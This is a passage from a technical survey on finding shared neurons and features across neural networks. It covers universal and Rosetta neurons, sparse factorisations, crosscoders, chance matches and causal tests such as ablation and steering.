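The unigram family includes neurons for single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one universal neuron. In later layers, almost every universal neuron raised or lowered the probability that the next token would come from a particular set. One raised the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

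Unigram, previous-token and position neurons respond to properties directly visible in the text, so regressing out the token's identity and position, as suggested earlier, would remove much of the agreement between models. This makes the syntax and semantic neurons more interesting, although they are harder to label automatically.

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of other neurons, measured before the nonlinearity, are roughly normally distributed. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights.

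Many universal neurons are near-duplicates of each other. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, so the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium represent considerably fewer signals. Very few near-duplicates have nearly the same weights, however. They may also carry different, rarer signals, or each may compute the same signal with its own errors, which would partly cancel when the model combines the neurons' outputs.

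### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. They compared one model with each of the other four at checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The table gives the average percentage of neurons whose excess correlation was above each threshold.

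| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

So most of the universal neurons had already appeared by the first checkpoint. The threshold affects the share much more than the checkpoint does, since lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% from Gurnee and colleagues, who averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four models. Nandan and colleagues assessed each pair of models separately, so a neuron can count as universal in one pair but not in another.

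More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint. The rate exceeded 90% in the last two layers and was lowest in the middle ones. Consecutive checkpoints come from the same training run, so some persistence is expected.

Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities changed substantially and the loss rose, while zeroing non-universal neurons as a control made little difference. Zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer alone had a far larger effect than zeroing those in any deeper layer.

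The control is hard to interpret. According to the paper, it covered all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total. It would be very surprising if a language model worked almost as well without 94% of its MLP neurons, so the actual control set was probably smaller, but the paper doesn't give its size. A fair control would have the same number of neurons in each layer as the universal set, with similar activations and output weights, because universal neurons tend to have large weights.

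Part of the damage could also come from zeroing neurons that respond to the start of a text. If these neurons help produce the massive activations at the first token, zeroing them could harm the model on any text. The experiment therefore suggests that universal neurons matter as a group, but not that each one contributes the signal it appears to detect.

### Matches that hold in both directions

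Excess correlation allows many neurons in one model to have the same best match in another. A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. Suppose neurons A1 and A2 in model A have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1 and lower correlations with every other neuron in model B. Both have B1 as their best match, but B1's best match is A1, so only A1 and B1 form a pair.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) applied a looser version of this rule to image models, including classifiers, models trained without labels, and generators. Two neurons matched if each was among the other's five best matches. For each comparison, a generator produced 1,600 images, which the other models then processed. Neurons from several models counted as one shared unit if they all matched the same neuron in the generator. To group near-duplicates, the method also matched the generator with itself and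 clustered the neurons that matched each other. This typically left around 50 concepts, such as edges, faces or the colour red.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the one-best-match rule to much larger models. Their language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. Their image models had between about 80 million and 5 billion. They compared language models of similar size from different families on about 10 million tokens. Because the families split text into tokens differently, they averaged each neuron's activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models share.

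The models in each pair differ in architecture and often in training data, so a match between them is stronger evidence than a match between two seeds of the same model. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so the number of Rosetta neurons can't be compared directly with the number of universal neurons.

### Larger models have more matches but a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues found that the number of Rosetta neurons grows like xᵅ, where x is the number of neurons in the models and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With α = 0.6, this 50-fold increase gives about ten times as many matches, but their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. The image models had exponents in the same range, except for DINOv3, which showed no steady increase. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because DINOv3's training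 places extra constraints on the intermediate activations.

They explain the trend as competition for a limited number of neurons. Suppose a network represents more signals than it has neurons, and the signal ranked r has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β > 1. Let sᵣ measure how well one neuron isolates the signal, as the variance that the signal contributes to that neuron divided by the variance from everything else. A network with N neurons then has to

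maximise Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ) subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a signal further brings less and less benefit. The solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 otherwise,

where r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The number of signals isolated well enough to match across models grows at the same rate. If β = 2, four times as many neurons give only twice as many matches. The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2, but Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β independently, so the good fit is only weak support for the explanation.

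The theory also predicts that matched neurons become more selective in larger models, while the rest carry more mixed signals. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a neuron's output weights affect a few tokens strongly or many tokens weakly. Matched neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 became more selective with size, while the others stayed close to zero on this measure. For image models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether each neuron's 20 most activating images shared a single visual feature. As model size increased, this was true of a larger share of matched neurons and a smaller share of the others.

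Stricter selection could explain part of the rise, because a smaller share of neurons qualifies in larger models. It wouldn't explain why the remaining neurons became less selective in the image models.

In larger models, matched neurons also responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues took one Rosetta neuron from Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript and used it to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. About 98% of the functions it selected were JavaScript, compared with 9% for a non-matched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript and 6% for random selection. A single neuron can therefore be enough to detect a fairly specific signal, at least in this hand-picked case.

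### How many matches arise by chance

Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 medium models involved about 39 billion correlations. The highest correlation expected by chance grows only slowly with the number of candidates, so even a search this large need not produce impressive matches by chance. With 10,000 independent tokens and 98,304 unrelated, normally distributed neurons to choose from, the best match would have a correlation of about 0.04. *Foundational principles for large scale inference* (2015) reports that 200 samples are enough to detect correlations above 0.6 reliably among ten billion variables, and that fewer than 100 are enough for ten thousand variables. The threshold still needs some margin, because *Large Scale Correlation Screening* (Hero, 2011) shows that the number of chance discoveries rises abruptly once the threshold falls below a critical value.

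Rarely active neurons are a bigger concern, because a few tokens can determine their correlations. Suppose two unrelated neurons have a variance of 1 on ordinary tokens, but both reach 1,000 on the same single token out of 100,000. That token adds about 10 to each variance and to their covariance, so their correlation is about 0.91. Recomputing the correlation on new documents, or without the most extreme tokens, would show that the match is spurious.

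The mutual-match rule needs a different check because it has no threshold. Suppose two models have N neurons each and all the similarities between them are independent random numbers. A pair is a mutual match if its similarity is the highest of the 2N − 1 values that involve either neuron, which happens with probability 1/(2N − 1). Chance alone would therefore produce about N/2 mutual matches among the N² pairs, and about half of each model's neurons would count as shared.

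Chance matches are much rarer in practice. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the token positions of one model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. Presumably a few neurons were the best match for many others, which leaves few mutual pairs. Untrained networks also had few matches, even though both networks received the same text, so shared input alone doesn't explain the result.

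Shuffling individual tokens also removes the dependence between neighbouring tokens, so shuffling whole documents of similar length would be a stricter test. Dravid and colleagues found that the set of matches for Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B became more stable as they increased the sample from a thousand tokens to 100 million.

### Single copies and split signals

Matching finds a signal only if a single neuron in each model isolates it fairly well. Under the assumptions of Dravid and colleagues, if two neurons carry the same signal with isolation s and their other signals are unrelated, their correlation is s/(1 + s). When the signal accounts for a quarter of each neuron's variance, s is 1/3 and the correlation is only 0.25.

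Now suppose each model spreads the signal over four such neurons, whose other signals are all unrelated. Adding up the four neurons multiplies s by four, while the other signals partly cancel. The correlation between the two models' sums is 0.57, and it would be 0.8 with twelve neurons in each model. One-to-one matching would miss this signal no matter how many tokens one recorded, but sparse CCA or a sparse SVD of the cross-correlation table could find it.

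Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, already used methods for both cases. Besides matching neurons one to one, they predicted each neuron in one network from a few neurons in another, and grouped neurons from both networks into clusters. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, point out that the prediction method fits a separate model for every neuron and doesn't handle signals split across several neurons in both networks. CCA handles those signals, but Uriot and Izzo warn that it can fit spurious correlations, especially when many neurons are noisy.

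Even small groups of neurons may rarely match completely. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found almost no small sets of neurons that span nearly the same space in two networks. Polysemantic neurons can fail this demanding test because they can share one signal while differing in all the others, so the result is stronger evidence against shared groups of neurons than against shared signals.

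A sparse component can also join signals that matching would keep apart. Suppose both models have one neuron for French text and one for legal text, each an exact copy of its counterpart, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.1. The cross-correlation table is

| | French, model B | Legal, model B |
|---|---|---|
| French, model A | 1 | 0.1 |
| Legal, model A | 0.1 | 1 |

One-to-one matching returns the two correct pairs. A sparse SVD limited to two neurons per model weights both signals equally, because this scores 1.1 and either pair alone scores 1. The resulting component has the right neurons, but it blends French and legal text, a combination that no single neuron in either model represents.

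It therefore makes sense to match single neurons first and use a sparse method for the unmatched neurons. A researcher could also start from a matched pair and add a neuron only if it raises the correlation between the models on held-out documents. In the French and legal example, the correlation is already 1, so this rule would add no neurons.

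## Sparse factorisations fitted to activations

Matching neurons one at a time misses any signal spread over several neurons. A factorisation can find such a signal because it fits whole groups at once. Sparse PCA, sparse SVD and sparse CCA are natural choices, but studies that use them to choose neurons or features across layers or networks appear to be rare or nonexistent. Barez and colleagues devote sections of their survey to non-negative matrix factorisation, PCA and independent component analysis as alternatives to SAEs, but none to sparse PCA, sparse SVD or CCA.

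*Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019) takes a similar approach. It decomposes a table of one layer's neuron activity into patterns ranked by significance, much as an SVD does. The analysis works for any set of hidden neurons, but the paper leaves open whether decomposing patterns across layers makes sense.

The published evidence therefore comes from methods related to sparse SVD and sparse PCA. These also describe activations as a sum of patterns, each made of two factors, but differ in which factor they keep sparse.

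### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

The closest relative is the method of Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They arrange the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix A with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, which is the transpose of X, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a pattern over neurons, like a loading vector, and the matching row of Y gives the strength of that pattern at every token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) because the entries of Y can't be negative but those of Z can. A PCA component can be positive for French text and negative for code. SNMF needs a separate pattern for each, and two such patterns are usually easier to name than one component that combines them with opposite signs.

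The algorithm starts from random matrices and repeats these steps:

1. Hold Y fixed and compute Z by least squares.
2. In each column of Z, keep the largest p% of the entries by absolute value and set the rest to zero.
3. Hold Z fixed and multiply every entry of Y by a factor that reduces the error and is never negative.

With one pattern z, the third step converges to a score of max(zᵀa, 0)/‖z‖² for a token with activations a. The first step then makes z proportional to the sum of all tokens' activations, weighted by their scores. So apart from centring, SNMF with one pattern is the truncated power method with negative token scores set to zero. With several patterns, SNMF fits them together, so it avoids the problems of deflation.

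Shafran and colleagues set p to 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and to 5% for GPT-2 Small. That is about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer and about 154 of the 3,072 in a GPT-2 layer. These groups are too large for a person to inspect neuron by neuron.

### How well the neuron groups detect concepts

For each pattern, GPT-4o-mini described what the most strongly activating tokens had in common. It then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the pattern and the activations at every token, took the maximum in each sentence, and averaged the maxima for each set of five. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages, so a score of zero means the pattern responds equally to both kinds of sentence.

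More than 75% of the patterns had a positive score across most layers and models. The scores were similar to or better than those of large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than those of small SAEs trained on the same data as SNMF. The test sentences were new, so these scores are some evidence that the same neuron groups recur on new text, at least within one layer.

The comparison with SAEs is less informative than it looks. Shafran and colleagues fitted SNMF to only 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. They trained 252 small SAEs on such data to find good settings, but say that the small dataset and the limit of 100 features made training unstable. The public SAEs didn't have this problem, but their scores come from different concepts, since each method is tested on descriptions of its own features.

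The scores also say little about how many neurons a group needs. The table shows the average for Llama-3.1-8B at different values of p.

| Neurons kept | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 2.60 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 2.29 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 1.78 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.51 |

Shafran and colleagues conclude that 1% is the best setting, but 10% has a higher score in four of the six layers. Most of the differences are small compared with the standard deviation across patterns, which is 0.6 to 1.7. Steering tests, which the next section covers, favour 1% more consistently.

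Three ways of choosing the starting matrices also gave similar scores. The method may still find different neurons each time, because different groups can detect concepts equally well. Comparing the columns of Z between runs would test this.

### Groups that share neurons

Shafran and colleagues also applied SNMF to 200 sentences about units of time. The patterns for the seven days of the week shared many of their strongest neurons, and each also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days. Randomly chosen patterns overlapped little with any of the day patterns.

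Sparse PCA would probably describe such groups differently. Suppose two days have the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), which share three neurons and have one each of their own. Their cosine similarity is 0.75, so a method that requires perpendicular loadings can't return both. If the two days are equally common, PCA without centring gives components proportional to (2, 2, 2, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, −1). The first is a general weekday signal and the second contrasts the two days. SNMF can return the original patterns because it doesn't require them to be perpendicular.

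The general weekday signal is also real, so neither description is wrong. To find both levels, Shafran and colleagues ran SNMF again on the columns of Z, with fewer patterns each time. In GPT-2 Small, patterns for single days merged into patterns for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days in general. The chosen number of patterns therefore partly determines whether a selected group represents "Tuesday" or "day of the week".

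SNMF analyses one layer at a time. Shafran and colleagues mention a 2021 study that applied a related non-negative method to transformer embeddings across layers, though mainly for linguistic analysis. To find a signal shared by several models, one could fit a single Y to all of them and give each model its own sparse Z. Each pattern would then have one shared token signal and a group of neurons in each model, which is essentially what sparse simultaneous component methods return.

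### Sparse components in the visual brain and in image networks

In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) used a second related method to compare artificial networks with the human brain. They used brain scans of four people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. The scans measured activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. For each person, they factorised the image-by-voxel table of activity into 20 components. They required both factors to be non-negative and gave them exponential priors, which favour small values much as an L1 penalty does. They factorised the unit activations of several image networks in the same way.

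Rotating the axes doesn't change the image scores from PCA, but it does change those from non-negative factorisation. Suppose there are two units and the true loading vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a rotation of 9 degrees, they become (0.99, 0.16) and (−0.16, 0.99). PCA can still use these vectors, but a non-negative method can't use the second because it has a negative entry, so it must find different components. The method's preference for sparsity also makes its results depend on the axes, as it would in sparse PCA.

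To compare two systems, Marvi and colleagues find the component with the highest score for each image. They run the factorisation 50 times and record, in a table for each system, the fraction of runs in which each pair of images has the same top component. A pair that shares a top component in 30 runs has an entry of 0.6. The correlation between the two systems' tables is their sparse component alignment (SCA). SCA requires the same images for both systems, but voxels don't have to be matched to units.

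One simulation rotated data built from sparse components by 2.25 to 9 degrees in some or all of the planes formed by pairs of axes. SCA scores fell as the angle or the number of planes increased. Scores from representational similarity analysis (RSA), a standard measure that compares which pairs of images produce similar activity across all units, hardly changed.

Small individual rotations can add up to a large one. With 100 axes, the first axis lies in 99 of these planes. If each rotation is 9 degrees, the axis ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.29 to its original direction, since cos(9°)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.29. At 2.25 degrees, the similarity is 0.93. The simulation shows that SCA depends on the axes, as intended, but it doesn't show that every slight rotation destroys the alignment.

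The brain has three main pathways for high-level vision. The ventral pathway is associated with recognising objects, the lateral one with motion and social information, and the dorsal one with visually guided action. The table compares these pathways with trained image networks, using figures from Marvi and colleagues, whose main example is the classifier AlexNet. Linear encoding measures how well a weighted sum of network units predicts each voxel.

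| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Measured by SCA, the networks are three to four times as similar to the ventral pathway as to the other pathways, whose scores are close to those of an untrained network. The other two measures show a smaller difference in that direction, or none. The ventral components also have recognisable content, such as faces, scenes, bodies, food and text.

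Marvi and colleagues conclude that the networks and the ventral pathway share similar axes. But when they matched the components one to one, the components were only modestly similar in all three pathways. The clear difference between pathways therefore depends on comparing how images are grouped, not just on the components themselves. This supports a shared signal across images but doesn't identify corresponding sets of units. Voxels are also much coarser than neurons.

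### One code, several decoders

Crosscoders, which came up earlier because PC1 makes their features unstable, are the most direct attempt to find signals shared between models. For models m = 1, …, M with activations hₘ on the same token, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, write the crosscoder as

z = σ(Σₘ Wₘhₘ + b), and then ĥₘ = Dₘz.

The encoder combines the activations of all the models into one code z, in which the function σ leaves only a few features active. Each model m has its own decoder Dₘ, which reconstructs that model's activations hₘ from z as ĥₘ. Training minimises the total squared reconstruction error, Σₘ‖hₘ − ĥₘ‖².

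The values of one crosscoder feature across tokens correspond to the shared token pattern in simultaneous component analysis, and the feature's column in each model's decoder corresponds to that model's loading vector. These vectors are generally dense, as in an SAE, so a crosscoder can indicate that two models share a signal but doesn't return a short list of neurons.

Researchers decide whether a feature is shared by comparing the lengths of its decoder vectors. For two models A and B, the relative decoder norm of feature i is

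Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖/(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value near 1 means the feature is specific to model A, a value near 0 means it is specific to model B, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it. For example, a decoder vector of length 3 in A and 1 in B gives 0.75. The measure depends on scale, so if all of A's activations were ten times as large, an equally shared feature would have a value of 0.91 instead of 0.5. For models of different widths, Yu and colleagues divide the L1 norm of each decoder vector by the square root of the model's width before computing the shares.

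Yu and colleagues point out that the shared code also doesn't reveal which model made a feature fire. They compared a small language model before and after training on feedback from a teacher (a larger or better-trained model), with all three models in one crosscoder. To isolate the small model before or after training, they fed its activations from that stage into both of its inputs and kept the teacher's input fixed. For more than 98% of the small model's frequently used features, the firing rate changed by less than 20%. The lengths of the decoder vectors couldn't have shown this, because they describe what a feature adds to a model's activations, not how often the model uses it.

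### Why crosscoders favour shared features

A shared feature reduces the error in two models but takes up only one place among the active features. Suppose one place is left for a token. A shared feature would reduce the squared error by 1 in each model, and a feature specific to model A would reduce it by 1.5 in A. The shared feature takes the place because it reduces the total error by 2 rather than 1.5, even though the specific signal is stronger in model A.

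Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 occurred in only one of two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned these 102 concepts later in training than the shared ones. They then compared the real models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.888, which means the decoder vector in Qwen was about 13% as long as the one in Llama. The 500 features most specific to Qwen averaged 0.165, which means the vector in Llama was about 20% as long as the one in Qwen.

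Jiralerspong and Bricken's remedy is to divide the features into three groups before training: shared, specific to A, and specific to B. Each model's decoder cannot use the features specific to the other model. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the specific concepts but usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to one model. They accept this because they want to find differences that could matter for safety. A researcher looking for shared signals has the opposite priority, because a shared concept wrongly assigned to one model is a missed match.

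The bias is especially strong when one model is a slightly altered copy of the other. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) studies models fine-tuned on a narrow topic. The resulting changes are rare and small, so they contribute little to the total error, and shared features take nearly all the places. The paper adds a term to the training loss for the difference between the two models' activations, and allows only non-shared features to reduce that term.

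This bias makes it hard to interpret a crosscoder that finds almost no specific features. Yu and colleagues found none for the small model after training, and only 42 and 30 for the two larger teachers. Their other measurements also suggest that training mostly changed how existing features were used, but the counts alone can't rule out new features that the crosscoder missed.

### How an L1 penalty can hide sharing

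Some crosscoders don't fix the number of active features but use an L1 penalty, which adds up each feature's activity times the lengths of its decoder vectors. This creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose one feature contributes a signal of strength 1 to model A and 0.3 to model B. If x and y are the rebuilt strengths at one token, the crosscoder has to

minimise (1 − x)² + (0.3 − y)² + λ(x + y).

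The solution soft-thresholds both strengths at λ/2. With λ = 0.5, they become 0.75 and 0.05. The relative decoder norm rises from 0.77 to 0.94, so a feature that both models have looks almost specific to A. With λ = 0.6 or more, it looks entirely specific to A.

An L1 penalty also doesn't favour representing a shared signal as one joint feature over two separate ones. A joint feature with an activity of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, have a penalty of λ each, for the same total. A limit on the number of active features does favour the joint feature, because it counts as one feature instead of two. For these reasons, Yu and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues both use such a limit, and cite earlier work by Minder and colleagues on the artefacts of the L1 penalty.

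The same pair of models could appear to share more or fewer features depending on how the crosscoder enforces sparsity, so a count of shared features is more convincing if it holds under both kinds of sparsity constraint.

### Models with very different activations

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small language models trained from scratch on the same data, one ordinary and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders overestimate sharing when the models' activations differ greatly.

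They then forced a fixed group of features to have the same decoder vector in both models. To separate shared from specific features, the penalty on the fixed group had to be about 0.7 times the penalty on the rest. Earlier work had recommended 0.1 to 0.2 times for comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. The modified crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and classified 18,940 features (82%) as shared, 3,226 as specific to the ordinary model and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts. Outside the fixed group, however, a shared feature's decoder vectors in the two models were often dissimilar, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions.

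Low cosine similarity between decoder vectors is weaker evidence against sharing than Chaudhari and colleagues assume. If two separately trained models represent the same signals in rotated coordinates, their vectors for a perfectly shared signal will usually be almost perpendicular. The models still share the token pattern, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. But rotation doesn't readily explain vectors that point in exactly opposite directions, so part of the sharing could still be spurious.

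One way to check is to fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's on separate data, then apply it to the decoder vectors before comparing them. Jiralerspong and Bricken use such a map to test whether a feature has the same effect on the behaviour of both models. To support a claim about shared signals, it would also help to train a separate SAE on each model and check whether both SAEs contain features with the same token pattern. If a signal appears only in the crosscoder's joint code, the crosscoder may have created the match.

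### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often judge a set of units by whether the texts that activate it have an obvious theme. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show how misleading this can be. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on these altered versions:

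- models with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings kept;
- the models at the start of training;
- trained models that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on the texts that activated the feature. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, SAEs from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Only the SAEs from models that received noise scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

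This is probably because text already has a sparse structure that a random network largely preserves. A random network still gives a word such as "serendipitous" a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on it. The explanation "the word serendipitous" then scores almost perfectly, even though the network is untrained.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differ in how many distinct tokens activate a feature. They measured this by the entropy −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ, where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth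 in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the features of models that received noise also had it.

These results concern SAE features, but the same problem probably affects neuron groups. SNMF's detection scores in Llama-3.1-8B were highest in layer 0, where activations are still close to the input tokens. One of the concepts found in that model was the word "resonate". Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier to decompose because it mixes fewer concepts. The scores could also be high because single words are easy to describe and detect.

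A readable theme doesn't show that a selected set of neurons or features reflects anything the model learned. A better test is to run the same selection on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the scores and the entropy. Recurrence across separately trained models is harder to produce with random weights, since Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks.

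## Whether the selected units change what the model does

A set of neurons can explain a lot of variance and recur in several models but still have hardly any effect on the output. Suppose a model's preference for "is" over "are" as the next word depends on two uncorrelated neurons:

m = 0.01a₁ + 10a₂.

If a₁ has a standard deviation of 10 and a₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first neuron has 99.99% of the combined variance, so sparse PCA limited to one neuron would select it, even though the second neuron causes 99% of the variance in m.

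For a whole layer with m = gᵀa, the variance of m is gᵀSg. Sparse PCA uses S, the covariance matrix of the activations, but not g, which depends on the weights of the later layers. High variance in the activations therefore doesn't guarantee a large effect on m. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, PC1 dominates the variance but seems to carry little information except where a text starts.

### Ablation, patching and steering

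Researchers mostly test whether a model uses a set of units by changing their activations in one of three ways:

- Ablation fixes the units at a constant value, either zero (zero ablation) or their average over a dataset (mean ablation).
- Activation patching replaces the units' activations on one input with their activations on another.
- Steering multiplies the activations by some factor or adds to them, to push the output in a chosen direction.

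Ablation tests whether the model's behavior depends on the selected units by replacing their activations with a constant. The choice of constant matters, as it did for the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Zeroing the activations removes their average as well as the variation around it. PCA measures only the variation, so mean ablation, which sets each unit to its average, is the fairer test of a component found with PCA.

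Patching is more specific than steering. If a researcher runs a model on "The parents", replaces some activations with those from "The parent", and the model then prefers "is" to "are", the inserted activations carry information about grammatical number that the model can use. Steering shows that the units can change the output, but it can push them to values that never occur naturally, so it's weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

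Ablating one neuron can hide its effect if another neuron backs it up. If m = max(a₁, a₂) and both neurons are at 1, setting either to zero leaves m at 1, and m falls only when both are set to zero. Ablation can also exaggerate an effect, as with the SAE features that jointly rebuild PC1, where ablating one does damage because it leaves the other uncancelled.

### Neurons chosen by their effect on the output

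*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for small sets of neurons that control a particular behaviour. Its main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences, such as "The athlete that the managers like" (which should continue with "does") and "The athletes that the managers like" (which should continue with "do"). The output measure m is the model's score (logit) for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

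Testing every neuron separately would take too many runs, so Arora and colleagues estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. The basic score is the change in the neuron's activation a between the two sentences times the slope of m with respect to a. This score can be wrong when the slope changes between the two activations. For example, if m = min(a, 1) and a rises from 0 to 2, the slope at the end is zero, so the score is zero even though m has risen by 1. Integrated gradients, an established method, uses the average slope between the two activations instead. The average here is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in m.

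Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes through the network in these experiments, and its results can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues prefer RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats parts of the nonlinear steps as constants, including the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation, which makes the remaining calculation easier to split among the neurons. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP also halves the gradient. Otherwise, in 2 × 3 = 6, each factor would get a score of 6, and the total would be 12, twice the true output. RelP is used only to rank the neurons, and the selected sets are tested on the original network.

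Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs per template, took the top k, and evaluated them on 40 new pairs. One measure, faithfulness, is

(m(C) − m(∅))/(m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model, C is the model with every neuron outside the set mean-ablated, and ∅ is the model with all the neurons mean-ablated. If these three values of m are 4, 3.7 and 1, faithfulness is 0.9. The other measure, completeness, applies the same formula after ablating the selected neurons and keeping the rest. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

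About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to both ideals, and Arora and colleagues describe a set of roughly 100 as enough to control the behaviour. They count a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions. The attention layers keep running and aren't counted as units, so the neurons aren't the whole mechanism.

Public SAEs did no better. With integrated gradients, a set of neurons had to be somewhat larger than a set of SAE features to work equally well, but with RelP it did not. Sets of MLP output coordinates had to be about 100 times as large, which fits the earlier argument that these coordinates, unlike neurons, have no special status. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results. All of these results come from four simple sentence templates, and less regular behaviour may well need more neurons.

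The neurons were selected for their effect on one difference between two scores, not for shared variance, so the result shows that small effective sets exist but not that sparse SVD would find them. A single component would probably miss many of the neurons in such a set, because neurons in the same computation can be active at different tokens and so not share a token pattern. For example, in a set of 500 for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons respond to the number of the subject at the start of the sentence, while neurons in the last few layers respond to the verb form at the end.

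### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can answer by going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, RelP found 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits. The researchers picked 23 neurons by hand, using automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

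Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its neurons had high scores and fitting descriptions. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

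The selection still needed human judgement. Besides choosing the 23 neurons, Arora and colleagues removed 12 that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so they seemed to carry no information specific to the question. A high score can therefore mean that a neuron contributes to every answer.

### Neurons chosen with labels

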